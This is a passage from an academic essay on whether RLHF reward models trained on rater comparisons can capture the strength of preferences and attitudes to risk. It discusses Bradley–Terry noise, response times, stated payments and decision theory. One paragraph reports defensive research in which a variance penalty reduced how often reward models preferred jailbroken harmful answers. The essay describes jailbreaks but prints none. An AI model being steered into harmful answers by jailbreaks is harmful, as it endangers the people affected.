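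This argument assumes that raters' errors depend on how strongly they prefer one response to another, and that this strength is the same quantity people average when they choose between gambles. Even perfect evidence for the first assumption would not establish the second.

### Errors that do not track the strength of a preference

B's position depends on how the noise is distributed. If the random fluctuations follow a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, the same two frequencies put B at 0.77 instead of 0.80. If the difference between two impressions has Cauchy noise, in which huge fluctuations are much more common, B is at 0.95, so policy 1 wins. Developers could in principle tell these cases apart by comparing A with C directly. A would win 99.6% of the time with normal noise, 99.3% under Bradley–Terry and 98.1% with Cauchy noise, so they would need hundreds or thousands of labels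 for that pair.

Without assumptions about noise, even the ranking of two outcomes is in doubt. Suppose a response $y$ is worth 1 more than $x$ to some rater, but her impression of the difference fluctuates. The fluctuation favours $x$ by 2 in 73% of comparisons and $y$ by 5.4 in the other 27%. The fluctuations average out to about zero, yet she picks $x$ 73% of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that choice frequencies alone reveal nothing about preferences without assumptions about noise, and that researchers cannot check these assumptions directly because nobody observes utility. They add that asymmetric noise arises naturally in some popular models of choice.

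Choices that are nearly certain pose a more practical problem. Under an old rule in psychophysics, differences are equal if people notice them equally often, "unless noticed always or never". Davidson and Marschak illustrate the exception with money. Everyone picks six cents over five, and a large sum over nothing. If equal frequencies meant equal differences, one cent would be worth as much as the large sum. They avoid this result by assuming that no choice in the set is ever certain, but concede that relaxing the assumption may not be easy.

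How often raters pick one chatbot response over another can easily fail to reflect how much better it is. A careful rater will almost always pick a correct answer over a copy with one spelling mistake, and over a copy that recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. Both frequencies are close to 100%, although the spelling mistake is trivial and the wrong dose could kill someone.

In the example with A, B and C, policy 1 wins only if $u(B)$ is above 0.9. If A beats B 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model puts $u(B)$ above 0.9 only if raters prefer C, the harmful error, to B, "I don't know", less than once in about 7,700 comparisons. But if raters press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons, C wins at least 1% of the time however harmful it is. This limits how bad C can appear and keeps the model's estimate of $u(B)$ from rising above 0.82.

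With one label per pair, developers do not measure frequencies nearly this precisely, which is why Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, consider it difficult to infer the strength of preferences from choices alone. The gap between a reward model's scores for B and C then depends partly on which pairs the network treats as similar. Whitfill and Slocum also found some direct evidence against the Bradley–Terry scale, because the amounts raters would pay for a better response do not fit it.

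### Raters who want different things

A win rate of 73% could mean that everyone has the same mild preference, or that most people prefer one response and a minority strongly prefers the other. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study this problem under an assumption otherwise favourable to current practice, that each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model. If one user compared every pair many times, her choices would reveal her utilities up to an additive constant. But if many users each make one comparison, even infinitely many comparisons do not always reveal which response has the highest average utility.

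They also calculate how much this can cost. Let every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let $k$ measure how consistently users choose, so that a gap of 1 in utility produces log-odds of $k$. For any training method there is a population for which the best policy has an average utility at least

$$\frac{k}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-k}}{1-e^{-k}}$$

times as high as the policy that the method finds. With $k=5$, a user picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 more than 99% of the time, and the factor is about 2.5. For large $k$, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad as this bound. It can grow exponentially with $k$ when the policy has to stay close to a reference model. A different method, Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no permitted rival beats in head-to-head comparisons, achieves the bound almost exactly. Part of RLHF's loss is therefore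 avoidable, but the rest comes from the labels.

The direction of the error matters for attitudes to risk, because standard training gives too little weight to strong preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, give an example in which 70% of users prefer a response to its alternative by 1 unit and the other 30% prefer the alternative by 10 units. On average, the response is worse by 2.3 units. But the majority picks it 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so it wins about 51% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, and would do so even if the minority's preference were a thousand times stronger.

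They prove that the standard method computes a weighted average of users' utilities when those utilities are linear in a response's features and the feature differences are normally distributed. Each user's weight is the average variance of her choices. On a single pair, this variance is 0.25 for a user who is evenly split and about 0.02 for one who picks the same response 98% of the time. People who are sure of their answers, perhaps because they recognise a dangerous mistake, therefore get less weight than people who are guessing.

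Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a similar case in which a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its mostly well-off customers. Most of these customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This benefits the majority slightly, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to afford college.

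They call the student's income *hidden context*, which is anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model. Their main theorem links RLHF to the Borda count when developers compare all pairs equally often. A response's Borda count averages how high it ranks within each hidden context, so extreme utilities lose their influence. A response already near the bottom for some group can fall only slightly further in the ranking, however much it harms them.

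The scores do rank responses by average utility if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every response, independently of the others. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues propose a method for an intermediate case, where individual utilities are spread symmetrically around their average. The response with the higher average utility then wins more than half of its comparisons with the other. Their *sign estimator* therefore fits scores that agree with as many labels as possible and ignores the size of the majorities. It recovers the ranking by average utility, but a ranking doesn't show where B lies between C and A. If utilities are linear in known features and the pairs are varied enough, the method also recovers everything except the unit. The scale then comes from the assumption of linearity,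 since the cube root of the same utility would produce the same majorities. The method would fail in the example with the two groups, where utilities are not symmetric and the worse response wins the majority.

To test the sign estimator, they simulated 200 people by giving GPT-4o-mini summaries of real people's answers to a long survey. For 43,834 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data, they asked it how likely each person was to prefer one response to the other. Standard training produced a utility vector 63° away from the population's average, and the sign estimator reduced this to 41°. It also reduced the share of pairs ranked differently from the population's average utility from about 13% to under 8%. The researchers calculated each simulated person's "true" utilities from her choice probabilities, using the Bradley–Terry formula. The experiment therefore tests how well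 the methods combine different people's preferences, but assumes that each person's noise tracks the strength of her preferences.

### Differences that raters miss

Raters can also be inconsistent because they fail to notice an important difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in quality from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A fluent answer with a subtle but dangerous flaw might win half of its comparisons with a sound one. The Bradley–Terry model would then give the two equal scores.

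Xing models the log-odds of choosing one response over another as $d+a\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see if she considered everything relevant, $a$ is how much attention the comparison gets, and $d$ is a default tendency, such as a liking for familiar formats. If $a$ is the same for every pair and $d$ is zero, attention changes only the unit of the scores. If $a$ varies, the scores can put responses in the wrong order even when most raters are right about every pair.

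In one of Xing's examples, three responses X, Y and Z have values of 2, 1 and 0. Y's advantage over Z is obvious but X's advantages are subtle, so X beats each of the others 60% of the time, while Y beats Z 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, Y wins 64% of its comparisons and X wins 60%, so the fitted model ranks Y first.

We cannot separate the effects of value, attention and defaults using choice probabilities alone. Even if we rule out defaults, any values that rank the responses correctly can fit the data if we assume a suitable level of attention for each pair. For instance, the win rates of 73% and 98% are compatible with $u(B)=0.95$ if a given difference in value affects the choice between A and B about five times as strongly as the choice between B and C. This is plausible because anyone can tell an answer from an "I don't know", but it may take an expert to recognise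 a harmful error. Without independent evidence about attention, we can therefore learn no more about $u(B)$ from the frequencies than from a ranking.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. If each model has a single score, the log-odds around any cycle of models must add up to zero. In a cycle of three, these are the log-odds that the first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Xing analysed 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models and found that 4.2% of the variation in log-odds was cyclic. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5% on average, with less than a 1% chance of producing 4.2% or more.

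The departure from a single score is therefore real but small, which gives Bradley–Terry some support. Xing also warns that mixing different prompts and voters can create cycles even when every voter is attentive. Some cycles may be sincere, since Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) conclude from two datasets that many violations of transitivity reflect real preferences rather than noise. But a good fit does not establish that the scores measure value. If raters always favour confident-sounding answers by the same amount, a single score can represent that tendency perfectly.

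### Response times

People usually choose faster when one option is clearly better, so response time is a second measure of how strongly they prefer it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times to replace some of the untestable assumptions about noise. They assume that a person decides faster when the difference she perceives between the options at that moment is larger, but they do not assume a particular formula for how much faster.

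Suppose someone picks $x$ over $y$ with probability $p>1/2$. Let $F_x(t)$ be the fraction of her choices of $x$ that take at most time $t$, and define $F_y(t)$ in the same way. Their first theorem states that she values $x$ at least as highly as $y$, whatever the shape of the noise, if

$$F_y(t)\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t)\quad\text{for every }t.$$

The condition rules out cases like the rater whose fluctuations occasionally favoured $y$ by 5.4. Whenever she picks $y$, she perceives a very large difference, so she chooses quickly. All of her choices of $y$ would be faster than any of her choices of $x$, which violates the condition, so we would know not to trust the majority.

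A second theorem concerns the strength of preferences and assumes symmetric noise. Let $m$ be the average difference in utility between $x$ and $y$. The person picks $y$ when the perceived difference falls below zero, which happens with probability $1-p$. By symmetry, the perceived difference exceeds $2m$ with the same probability. In those cases she makes her fastest choices of $x$, which are a fraction $(1-p)/p$ of all her choices of $x$. The response time at that percentile therefore corresponds to a perceived difference of $2m$, and a shorter time implies a larger $m$. If she picks $x$ 73% of the time, the relevant response time is at the 37th percentile, and if she picks it 98% of the time, it is at the 2nd. Average or median times would not work because they mix the size of the gap with the effects of noise.

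To use this theorem, researchers need many timed repetitions of the same choice, and the link between perceived differences and time must be the same for every pair. Chatbot responses vary in length and difficulty, and raters read at different speeds. Kaufmann and colleagues designed ResponseRank, a method for training reward models, for these problems. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as all those by one rater. Using only the order of the times, it ranks each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give larger score gaps to the faster comparisons. Developers can also replace response times with any other sign of a strong preference, such as agreement between raters.

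In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. It also recovered the relative sizes of utility gaps better. The researchers could check this because they had chosen the true utilities, but they had also generated the response times from them.

Their test on human data used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, with four judgements of each pair. It records how long raters took and whether they called each preference slight or clear. The team trained reward models with each of these signals and measured their accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark:

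| Sign of a strong preference | Result compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four raters | 3.0 percentage points better |
| Rater's own description (slight or clear) | 0.6 points better, not statistically significant |
| Response time | Poor, with no sign that times were informative |

Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that response times failed because the raters also spent time filling in categories and justifications. Agreement did help predict which response is better, but MultiPref contains no true utilities, so the test cannot show whether the gaps between scores became more accurate. Agreement can also be a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Everyone agrees that a minor spelling mistake makes an answer worse, while customers of the college admissions chatbot disagree about the Pell Grant even though some of them care about it enormously.

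### Strength of preference and attitude to risk

Suppose none of these problems arises. A single rater follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, notices everything that matters, and has compared every pair of responses many thousands of times. Her choices reveal a scale $v$ on which C is 0, B is 0.80 and A is 1, but we still do not know which policy she prefers.

Kaufmann and colleagues introduce their method with an AI system that must choose between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. They argue that the right choice depends on how strongly people prefer the good outcome to the mediocre one. This is correct if people rank lotteries by the average of $v$. But the rater might instead rank lotteries by the average of $f(v)$, where $f$ is some increasing function, while her choices between single responses continue to depend on $v$:

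| What she averages | Value of policy 1 | Value of policy 2 | Preferred policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | Policy 2 |
| Square root of $v$ | 0.89 | 0.90 | Policy 2 |
| Cube root of $v$ | 0.93 | 0.90 | Policy 1 |

The labels and choice frequencies are the same in all three rows. Her response times could be the same too, if they depend on differences in $v$. The function $f$ affects only her choices between lotteries, and she has not made any. In the example of the patient with the two medicines, Ann and Ben could make mistakes at the same rate when they compare single responses, even though Ann would demand much better odds before giving up a safe referral.

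The Bradley–Terry formula does not even determine which of its own numbers to average. If we set $w=e^r$, the formula becomes

$$P(y_1,y_2)=\frac{w(y_1)}{w(y_1)+w(y_2)},$$

which fits the same choices equally well. With $w$ equal to 1 for C, it is 49 for B and about 132 for A, so B now lies only 0.37 of the way from C to A. Developers would then accept a new harmful error in exchange for a single new correct answer, where the original scores required about four. RLHF averages $r$ and not $w$, but no comparison of single responses supports this choice over the alternative.

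Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, call a utility function *absolutely cardinal* if only its zero and unit are arbitrary, and *relatively cardinal* if this is true only once we have chosen a particular form of representation. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility is relatively cardinal because it is fixed up to zero and unit only if we represent preferences by expected utility, and the exponential of expected utility would rank lotteries just as well. Bradley–Terry scores are also relatively cardinal, since they depend on representing choice probabilities by differences in score. The two scales are cardinal relative to different kinds of evidence, so they need not coincide.

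The philosopher Patrick Suppes, whose work Baccelli and Mongin discuss, hoped to measure differences in utility from choices under uncertainty, from choice frequencies and from trade-offs between sure things. It takes a further argument to show that these three sources of evidence measure the same quantity. Baccelli and Mongin find it unclear whether Suppes regarded differences inferred from choice frequencies as differences in strength of preference.

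Davidson and Marschak define utility through choice frequencies, then state as a separate hypothesis that the utility of an even-chance wager is the average of the utilities of its two prizes. This hypothesis can be tested because it implies that a person should pick the better prize over the wager exactly as often as she picks the wager over the worse prize.

In the chatbot example, suppose the rater is offered a gamble with an even chance of A or C. If she averages $v$, she should pick A over the gamble 92% of the time, and the gamble over C 92% of the time. If she instead averages the cube root of $v$, she values the gamble the same as a sure response with $v = 0.125$. If her errors follow the same formula as before, she then picks A over the gamble about 99% of the time, but the gamble over C only about 65% of the time. This test would easily tell the two raters apart, but it requires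 asking about a gamble.

A defender could reply that it is simpler to suppose that a single scale of value governs both people's errors and their choices under risk. There is some evidence for a connection. In 1951, Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee estimated people's utilities from their decisions about bets, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report that these participants chose the better option more consistently when the gap in estimated utility was larger. But all of these choices involved bets. The general tendency is also compatible with many curved relationships between $v$ and risky utility, and the difference between a square root and a cube root was enough to reverse the choice of policy.

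There is also reason to expect the two scales to differ, because errors depend on how easily people can tell two responses apart, while caution about gambles depends on how they feel about a small chance of a terrible result. Someone could easily see that a response is harmful and still be willing to risk it, and someone who has trouble seeing the harm could still be very cautious.

### Distributions of scores

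Some reward models assign each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. It is tempting to read the spread of this distribution as information about risk. Siththaranjan and colleagues developed such models to detect hidden context. In one version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each response, and the probability that $a$ beats $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2+\sigma(b)^2}}\right),$$

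where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A response gets a wide distribution if its value seems to vary a lot between raters, or between the criteria that they applied. More data would not necessarily make the distribution narrower, because it does not represent the model's uncertainty about a single true score.

They tested this on an Anthropic dataset in which raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The identity of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores when they trained the model on the helpfulness labels alone, and 77% when they trained it on the harmlessness labels alone. When they mixed the two sets without marking which criterion each label used, the figure fell to 53%, which showed that the labels followed two different criteria.

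This spread does not measure a rater's attitude to risk. Information about the Pell Grant has a wide distribution because students' incomes differ, but each student knows her own income and faces no gamble when she reads it. If all raters agreed exactly on the values of A, B and C, every distribution could be very narrow. Policy 2 would still be a gamble between a correct answer and a harmful error, and the raters could still disagree about whether to take it.

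The spread can still be useful for safety. Siththaranjan and colleagues penalised responses with wide distributions, which they describe as risk aversion. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers, by counting how often the reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so for 25% of the prompts. In the version of their method that predicts means and standard deviations, the penalty reduced the rate from 31% to 20%, but accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell by two percentage points. In the version that predicts probabilities for a fixed list of scores, the penalty reduced the rate from 32% to 13% without losing accuracy. The penalty works because jailbroken answers tend to be both helpful and harmful, so the two sets of labels disagree about them. The researchers chose to apply the penalty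 themselves, and raters' comparisons of single responses do not determine how large it should be.

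## Whether sure choices involving money or trade-offs predict choices between gambles

Besides saying which sure outcome they prefer, raters can name the most they would pay for the better response, or describe which improvement on one question would make up for a worse answer to another. These judgments measure the gaps between outcomes without relying on raters' mistakes. To infer a preference between policies from them, we still need an assumption that connects sure choices to gambles, and each method makes a different one.

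### What raters would pay for a better response

Whitfill and Slocum built CardinalPrefs, a dataset of over 25,000 prompts with pairs of responses from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. They hired five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers. For each pair, a labeller put the better response on top and entered the most she would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. Some labels instead give the value relative to a reference improvement, which counts as 1. The labellers reported that each label took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison.

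In one example with a high value (6.34), the prompt is a request for common data structures. One response lists them, and the other is only a spreadsheet error message. In an example with a low value (0.13), both responses correctly explain the term "nuclear family", but one is more formal and informative. Each example would count as one win in a ranking.

No labeller paid for a response. Whitfill and Slocum cite evidence from experimental economics that stated and real payments are not very different, but labellers have little personal use for most of these responses, so they may have been judging how much the difference between responses ought to matter to somebody else. On a small separate set of examples that several people labelled, the labellers agreed about 67% of the time.

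To train on these labels, Whitfill and Slocum fit the difference between two responses' scores to the stated amount $w$, by minimising

$$\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2.$$

They first divide each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so that a labeller who names large sums doesn't count for more. Their experiments use CDPO, their version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) with the same squared error.

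The Bradley–Terry model implies a logistic distribution, but the distribution of the amounts has a sharper peak and thinner tails. This is weak evidence that the amounts do not fit the model, because the Bradley–Terry formula describes repeated choices between the same two responses, while the histogram of amounts pools thousands of different pairs with one label each. The histogram's shape therefore depends on which pairs it includes.

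A second, more informative comparison tested how well models predicted the labellers' amounts on held-out pairs. The model trained on amounts had a mean squared error 55.92% lower than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. CDPO had an advantage because its training objective was to predict those amounts. But the two errors should have been similar if the amounts had been random noise, or if ordinary labels had already contained the same information. So the amounts contain information that ordinary comparisons miss.

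### Whether the amounts improve training

Whitfill and Slocum first tested whether the amounts predict which of two models people prefer. The two models differed on only three prompts, so labellers could judge them as wholes. CDPO and DPO each chose a mixture of the two models using labels on single prompts. A method succeeded if it put more weight on the model the labeller preferred, and both counted as successful if the labeller was indifferent. CDPO succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3%. In the 48 cases where they disagreed, CDPO succeeded 92% of the time and DPO 33%. Whitfill and Slocum had piloted several versions of this experiment and expanded the one with promising results, so the measured gap may be somewhat too large.

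This is good evidence that people's valuations of separate improvements are roughly additive. But the labellers were in effect comparing two sets of three answers, each set a sure outcome, so they never had to decide whether a small chance of a terrible answer was acceptable.

In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the labellers, and CDPO received the exact differences between the reward model's scores. The resulting language model scored 50% higher on average than one trained with DPO, and did better after 2,000 steps than the DPO model did after more than 14,000. This shows how useful the sizes of differences can be if developers can measure them perfectly. However, judging success by the average score assumes that averaging is right.

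Finally, they trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on the real CardinalPrefs labels. The first five rows below show how often each trained model ranked held-out pairs correctly:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
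| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO is less accurate than DPO on style and somewhat more accurate on substance, as we would expect if raters pay more for substance. But both methods' accuracy is close to chance on the full set of pairs, and the results depend heavily on $\beta$, which controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The table uses $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, CDPO ranked 65% of all pairs correctly and DPO 50%, while with $\beta=0.25$ both ranked only 34% correctly. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

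### What Theorem 4.2 assumes about gambles

Whitfill and Slocum also prove that their method works in principle. If developers have a stated amount for every pair of responses to every prompt, fit a reward model to these amounts, and choose the feasible model with the highest average score, they will always get the most preferred feasible model (Theorem 4.2). Ordinary comparisons do not guarantee this (Theorem 4.1).

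As in Theorem 4.1, they assume that the developer's preference over language models satisfies the four axioms, including independence. They treat prompts as possible states of the world and a language model as an act that yields a lottery over responses in each state. A known theorem about such acts then guarantees that some function $r^{\text{true}}$ represents the preference, in the sense that the developer ranks models by

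$$\sum_x\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r^{\text{true}}(x,y).$$

This $r^{\text{true}}$ is a risky utility. Next, they assume that utility is *quasi-linear* in money, so a response together with $m$ dollars is worth $r^{\text{true}}(x,y)+m$. The most anyone would pay to replace $y$ with $y'$ is then $r^{\text{true}}(x,y')-r^{\text{true}}(x,y)$. With enough data, the fitted scores match $r^{\text{true}}$ except for an arbitrary constant added for each prompt, so the scores rank all models correctly.

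The prediction depends mostly on the assumption about money. Suppose a question concerns a serious illness, and the possible responses are again a correct answer (A), an honest "I don't know" (B) and a harmful error (C). A rater would pay \$4,000 to get B instead of C, and another \$1,000 to get A instead of B. On a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A, this puts B at 0.80. Policy 2, which gives A 90% of the time and C 10% of the time, scores 0.90 and beats policy 1, which always gives B.

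Her payments show that she ranks sure combinations of a response and money by the total $s=r+m$. But she would give the same rankings and name the same amounts if her risky utility were $f(s)$ for any increasing function $f$. For example, if $f(s)=-e^{-s/2000}$, she is moderately cautious about money and would pay up to about \$240 to avoid an even chance of winning or losing \$1,000. Her risky utility for B is then 0.94, so she prefers policy 1.

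If "quasi-linear" describes only a person's sure choices, her payments need not equal differences in $r^{\text{true}}$. If it describes her risky utility, the proof is valid, but it assumes that she is risk-neutral over money. The theorem therefore presupposes the attitude to risk that we wanted to measure. Whitfill and Slocum state the assumption in a footnote. It is less of a problem for trade-offs between prompts, which are their main concern.

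Stated amounts could still be useful in combination with gambles over money. If a rater finds B exactly as good as C plus \$4,000, and A exactly as good as C plus \$5,000, expected utility theory lets us substitute each response for its equivalent in any lottery. Her choice between policies 1 and 2 must then match her choice between a sure \$4,000 and a 90% chance of \$5,000, when she receives C either way. Researchers would have to ask her about gambles over money to learn her attitude to risk, but they could then apply it to responses without showing her a lottery over responses.

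### Trade-offs between separate goods

We can also measure value without money by using one good to measure another. Suppose a user asks a chatbot about a medicine and about a holiday. If she finds a correct medical answer with a dull holiday plan exactly as good as "I don't know" with a lively plan, then going from "I don't know" to the correct answer is worth as much to her as going from the dull plan to the lively one. With enough of these equalities, we can build a cardinal scale for the answers to each question. The method requires that her ranking of medical answers doesn't depend on which holiday plan she gets, and vice versa.

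Debreu proved that, under suitable conditions, a person's ranking of bundles of goods can be represented by a sum, with one function for each good. *A Conceptual Foundation for the Theory of Risk Aversion* (Aumann, 2016) measures attitudes to risk against this sum. Because the sum is derived from the person's own choices between sure bundles, it also works for goods without a natural unit, such as pain or office temperature. On this view, a person is risk-averse if the utility that represents her choices between gambles is a concave function of the sum.

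Suppose that a lively holiday plan and a correct medical answer each add 1 to the user's Debreu value. One chatbot always answers exactly one of her two questions well, and each question is equally likely to be the one. Another is equally likely to answer both well or both badly. Both chatbots answer each question well half the time, so a developer who adds up average scores rates them equally. The total value is always 1 with the first chatbot, and 0 or 2 with the second. If the user averages Debreu value, she is indifferent. If she averages its square root, she prefers the first chatbot, which averages 1, to the second, which averages about 0.71.

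Scott Richard had already defined risk aversion as a preference for this kind of hedging. Aumann proves that Richard's definition agrees with concavity relative to Debreu value, however we divide the goods into independent groups. For example, someone who hedges between today and tomorrow must also hedge between work and pleasure.

Aumann also defines risk aversion in terms of repeated choices. Someone might accept a sure gain of 4 units of Debreu value in place of an even chance of 0 or 10. If she faces this choice a thousand times and always takes the sure gain, she ends up with 4,000 units, while the gambles would almost certainly have given her close to 5,000, so her caution has made her worse off by her own ranking of sure outcomes. Aumann shows that, for long sequences of gambles that neither shrink to nothing nor grow without limit, risk-averse people are exactly those whose caution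 has this effect.

Trade-offs therefore provide the scale that the comparative definition of risk aversion lacked. We can call Ann risk-averse, without comparing her to anyone else, if her risky utility is concave relative to that scale. But her trade-offs don't show whether it is, because she would make the same sure choices whether she evaluated gambles by averaging Debreu value or its square root.

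### Bounds from sure choices

Sure choices might rule out some attitudes to risk even if they don't reveal a person's exact attitude. Suppose someone chooses between bundles of drinks and snacks, and at least one concave utility function represents her ranking of them. Debreu proved in 1976 that one such function is *least concave*, meaning that every other concave utility function for the same ranking is a concave transformation of it. If we know that the utility function describing her choices between gambles is also concave, then the least concave function gives a lower bound on her risk aversion.

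For instance, suppose she ranks bundles of $x$ drinks and $y$ snacks by the product $xy$. The least concave utility for this ranking is $\sqrt{xy}$. Any less concave version would grow faster than the quantities when both goods increase in proportion, and so would not be concave. Suppose she can have either 2 drinks and 8 snacks for sure, or a gamble with equal chances of 6 of each and nothing. Under $\sqrt{xy}$, the sure bundle has a utility of 4 and the gamble has an expected utility of 3. Anyone with the same ranking and a concave utility for gambles must therefore take the sure bundle, so we can predict her choice under risk from her sure choices and the assumption of concavity.

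However, that assumption is itself about risk, because a concave risky utility means that she never prefers a gamble between two bundles to their average. The result also requires outcomes that we can average, which is possible for drinks but not for chatbot responses. For money alone, the bound is trivial because the least concave utility is the amount of money itself.

The economist Raj Chetty derived a bound in the other direction in 2006, using decisions about how many hours to work. In the simplest case, a person's utility is $u(c)-v(l)$, where $c$ is her consumption and $l$ her hours of work. Let $w$ be her hourly wage and $y$ her income from other sources. From the condition that she cannot gain by working slightly more or less, we can derive her coefficient of relative risk aversion:

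$$\gamma=-\frac{c\,u''(c)}{u'(c)}=-\frac{c}{w}\cdot\frac{\partial l/\partial y}{\partial l^{c}/\partial w}.$$

Here $\partial l^{c}/\partial w$ is her response to a higher wage when we take away enough other income to leave her no better off. Suppose she spends \$50,000 a year and earns \$25 an hour. An extra \$1,000 of other income leads her to work 4 fewer hours a year, and a compensated raise of \$1 an hour leads her to work 8 more. Then $\gamma=1$, and she is indifferent between keeping her current consumption and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it.

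If money quickly lost its value to people as they got richer, they would work much less after a raise, but they usually don't. Chetty applied a more general formula to 33 sets of published estimates and found an average $\gamma$ of about 1. $\gamma$ could exceed 2 only if higher wages reduced work more sharply than any of these studies found.

Here too, sure choices alone don't determine risk aversion, because a person whose risky utility is $f(u(c)-v(l))$ would work the same hours as one whose risky utility is $u(c)-v(l)$. Chetty recognised that utility might not be a simple difference. If $f$ is concave, people value extra consumption more when they work more, and Chetty used evidence on how consumption changes when people's work varies unpredictably to limit the size of this effect. The bound therefore depends partly on evidence about behaviour under risk. It also concerns income, so it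 would apply to raters' attitudes towards chatbot responses only if we could express the value of those responses in money.

### Whether strength of preference is the same as risky utility

All these methods would become much more useful if riskless and risky utility were the same. Many decision theorists have thought that they are different. In 1982, James Dyer and Rakesh Sarin proposed measuring strength of preference with a function $v$ and treating risky utility as a transformation $u=f(v)$. For money, the usual measure of risk aversion then splits into two parts:

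$$-\frac{u''}{u'}=-\frac{v''}{v'}+v'\cdot\left(-\frac{f''(v)}{f'(v)}\right).$$

One part of risk aversion is that each extra pound matters less than the one before. The other is caution about risk itself. Two people could turn down the same bet for different reasons, one because losing £1,000 would hurt more than winning £1,000 would help, and the other because she dislikes taking chances.

David Bell and Howard Raiffa argued that $f$ should be linear or exponential. They reasoned that if $v$ already captures how much each improvement matters, a person has no reason to be more cautious about a gamble at one end of the scale than about a gamble with the same steps in $v$ at the other end. If they were right, one number would describe a person's whole attitude to risk, and a developer who had measured $v$ would need to ask each rater only one question about a gamble. But their argument is about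 how a rational person should choose, and raters might choose differently.

By contrast, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007) argue in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* that a single utility function might explain both choices between gambles and judgements of strength of preference. They argue that earlier studies found a difference between the two utilities because they assumed that people maximise expected utility. People treat some probabilities as larger or smaller than they are, which economists call probability weighting. Researchers who ignore this mistakenly attribute its effects to the utility function.

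According to the 2005 version of their paper, Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker recruited 50 economics students in France and excluded three who gave erratic answers. Each student received a flat fee, and all the choices were hypothetical, because the researchers wanted to use sums of 5,000 French francs (about \$830) or more.

They first measured utility from gambles. A student compared a 1/3 chance of 5,000 francs, and 2,000 otherwise, with a 1/3 chance of some larger amount $t_1$, and 1,000 otherwise. The researchers adjusted $t_1$ until she was indifferent. They then put $t_1$ in place of the 5,000 and looked for a new amount $t_2$, and so on up to $t_6$. If $\omega$ is the weight she gives to a probability of 1/3, each step satisfies

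$$\omega\,[U(t_{i+1})-U(t_i)]=(1-\omega)\,[U(2000)-U(1000)].$$

The right-hand side never changes, so all the steps have the same utility, even if the student misjudges the probability.

Next they measured strength of preference without any gambles. They asked which change was more important to her, from 5,000 francs to $t_1$ or from $t_1$ to some higher amount, and adjusted that amount until the changes seemed equal. They repeated this to get another series of equal steps. On average, the two series were close. The second step ended at 11,002 francs with gambles and 11,482 with judgements of strength, and the last step ended at 26,810 with gambles and 30,161 with judgements of strength. None of the differences was statistically significant.

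For 34 of the students, they also found the sure amounts that were as good as certain gambles, some with a 1/3 chance of the better prize and some with a 2/3 chance. They summarised each student's utility as a power of money. A power of 1 means that every extra franc matters equally, and a lower power means a more concave utility:

| Method | Median power |
|---|---|
| Equal steps from gambles | 0.77 |
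| Equal steps from strength of preference | 0.64 |
| Sure amounts for gambles with a 1/3 chance | 0.88 |
| Sure amounts for gambles with a 2/3 chance, assuming expected utility | −0.33 |
| The same, corrected for probability weighting | 0.77 |

The fourth row is the exception. If we assume expected utility, the students look far more cautious when the better prize has a 2/3 chance. This discrepancy disappears with the correction, which assumes that people treat a 2/3 chance as if it were about 0.51, as other studies had found.

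This is the best evidence that sure judgements can reveal the utility people use in gambles, but it has some weaknesses. The researchers did not measure the students' own probability weighting. The strength-of-preference series started from $t_1$, an amount taken from the gambles, so the two series were certain to agree at the start. After that, all five averages were higher for strength of preference, which Abdellaoui and colleagues attribute to a bias in the method. With 47 students, the study could have missed a modest difference. When students adjusted probabilities instead of amounts, the correction made the disagreement worse, and the researchers suspect a known bias in such questions.

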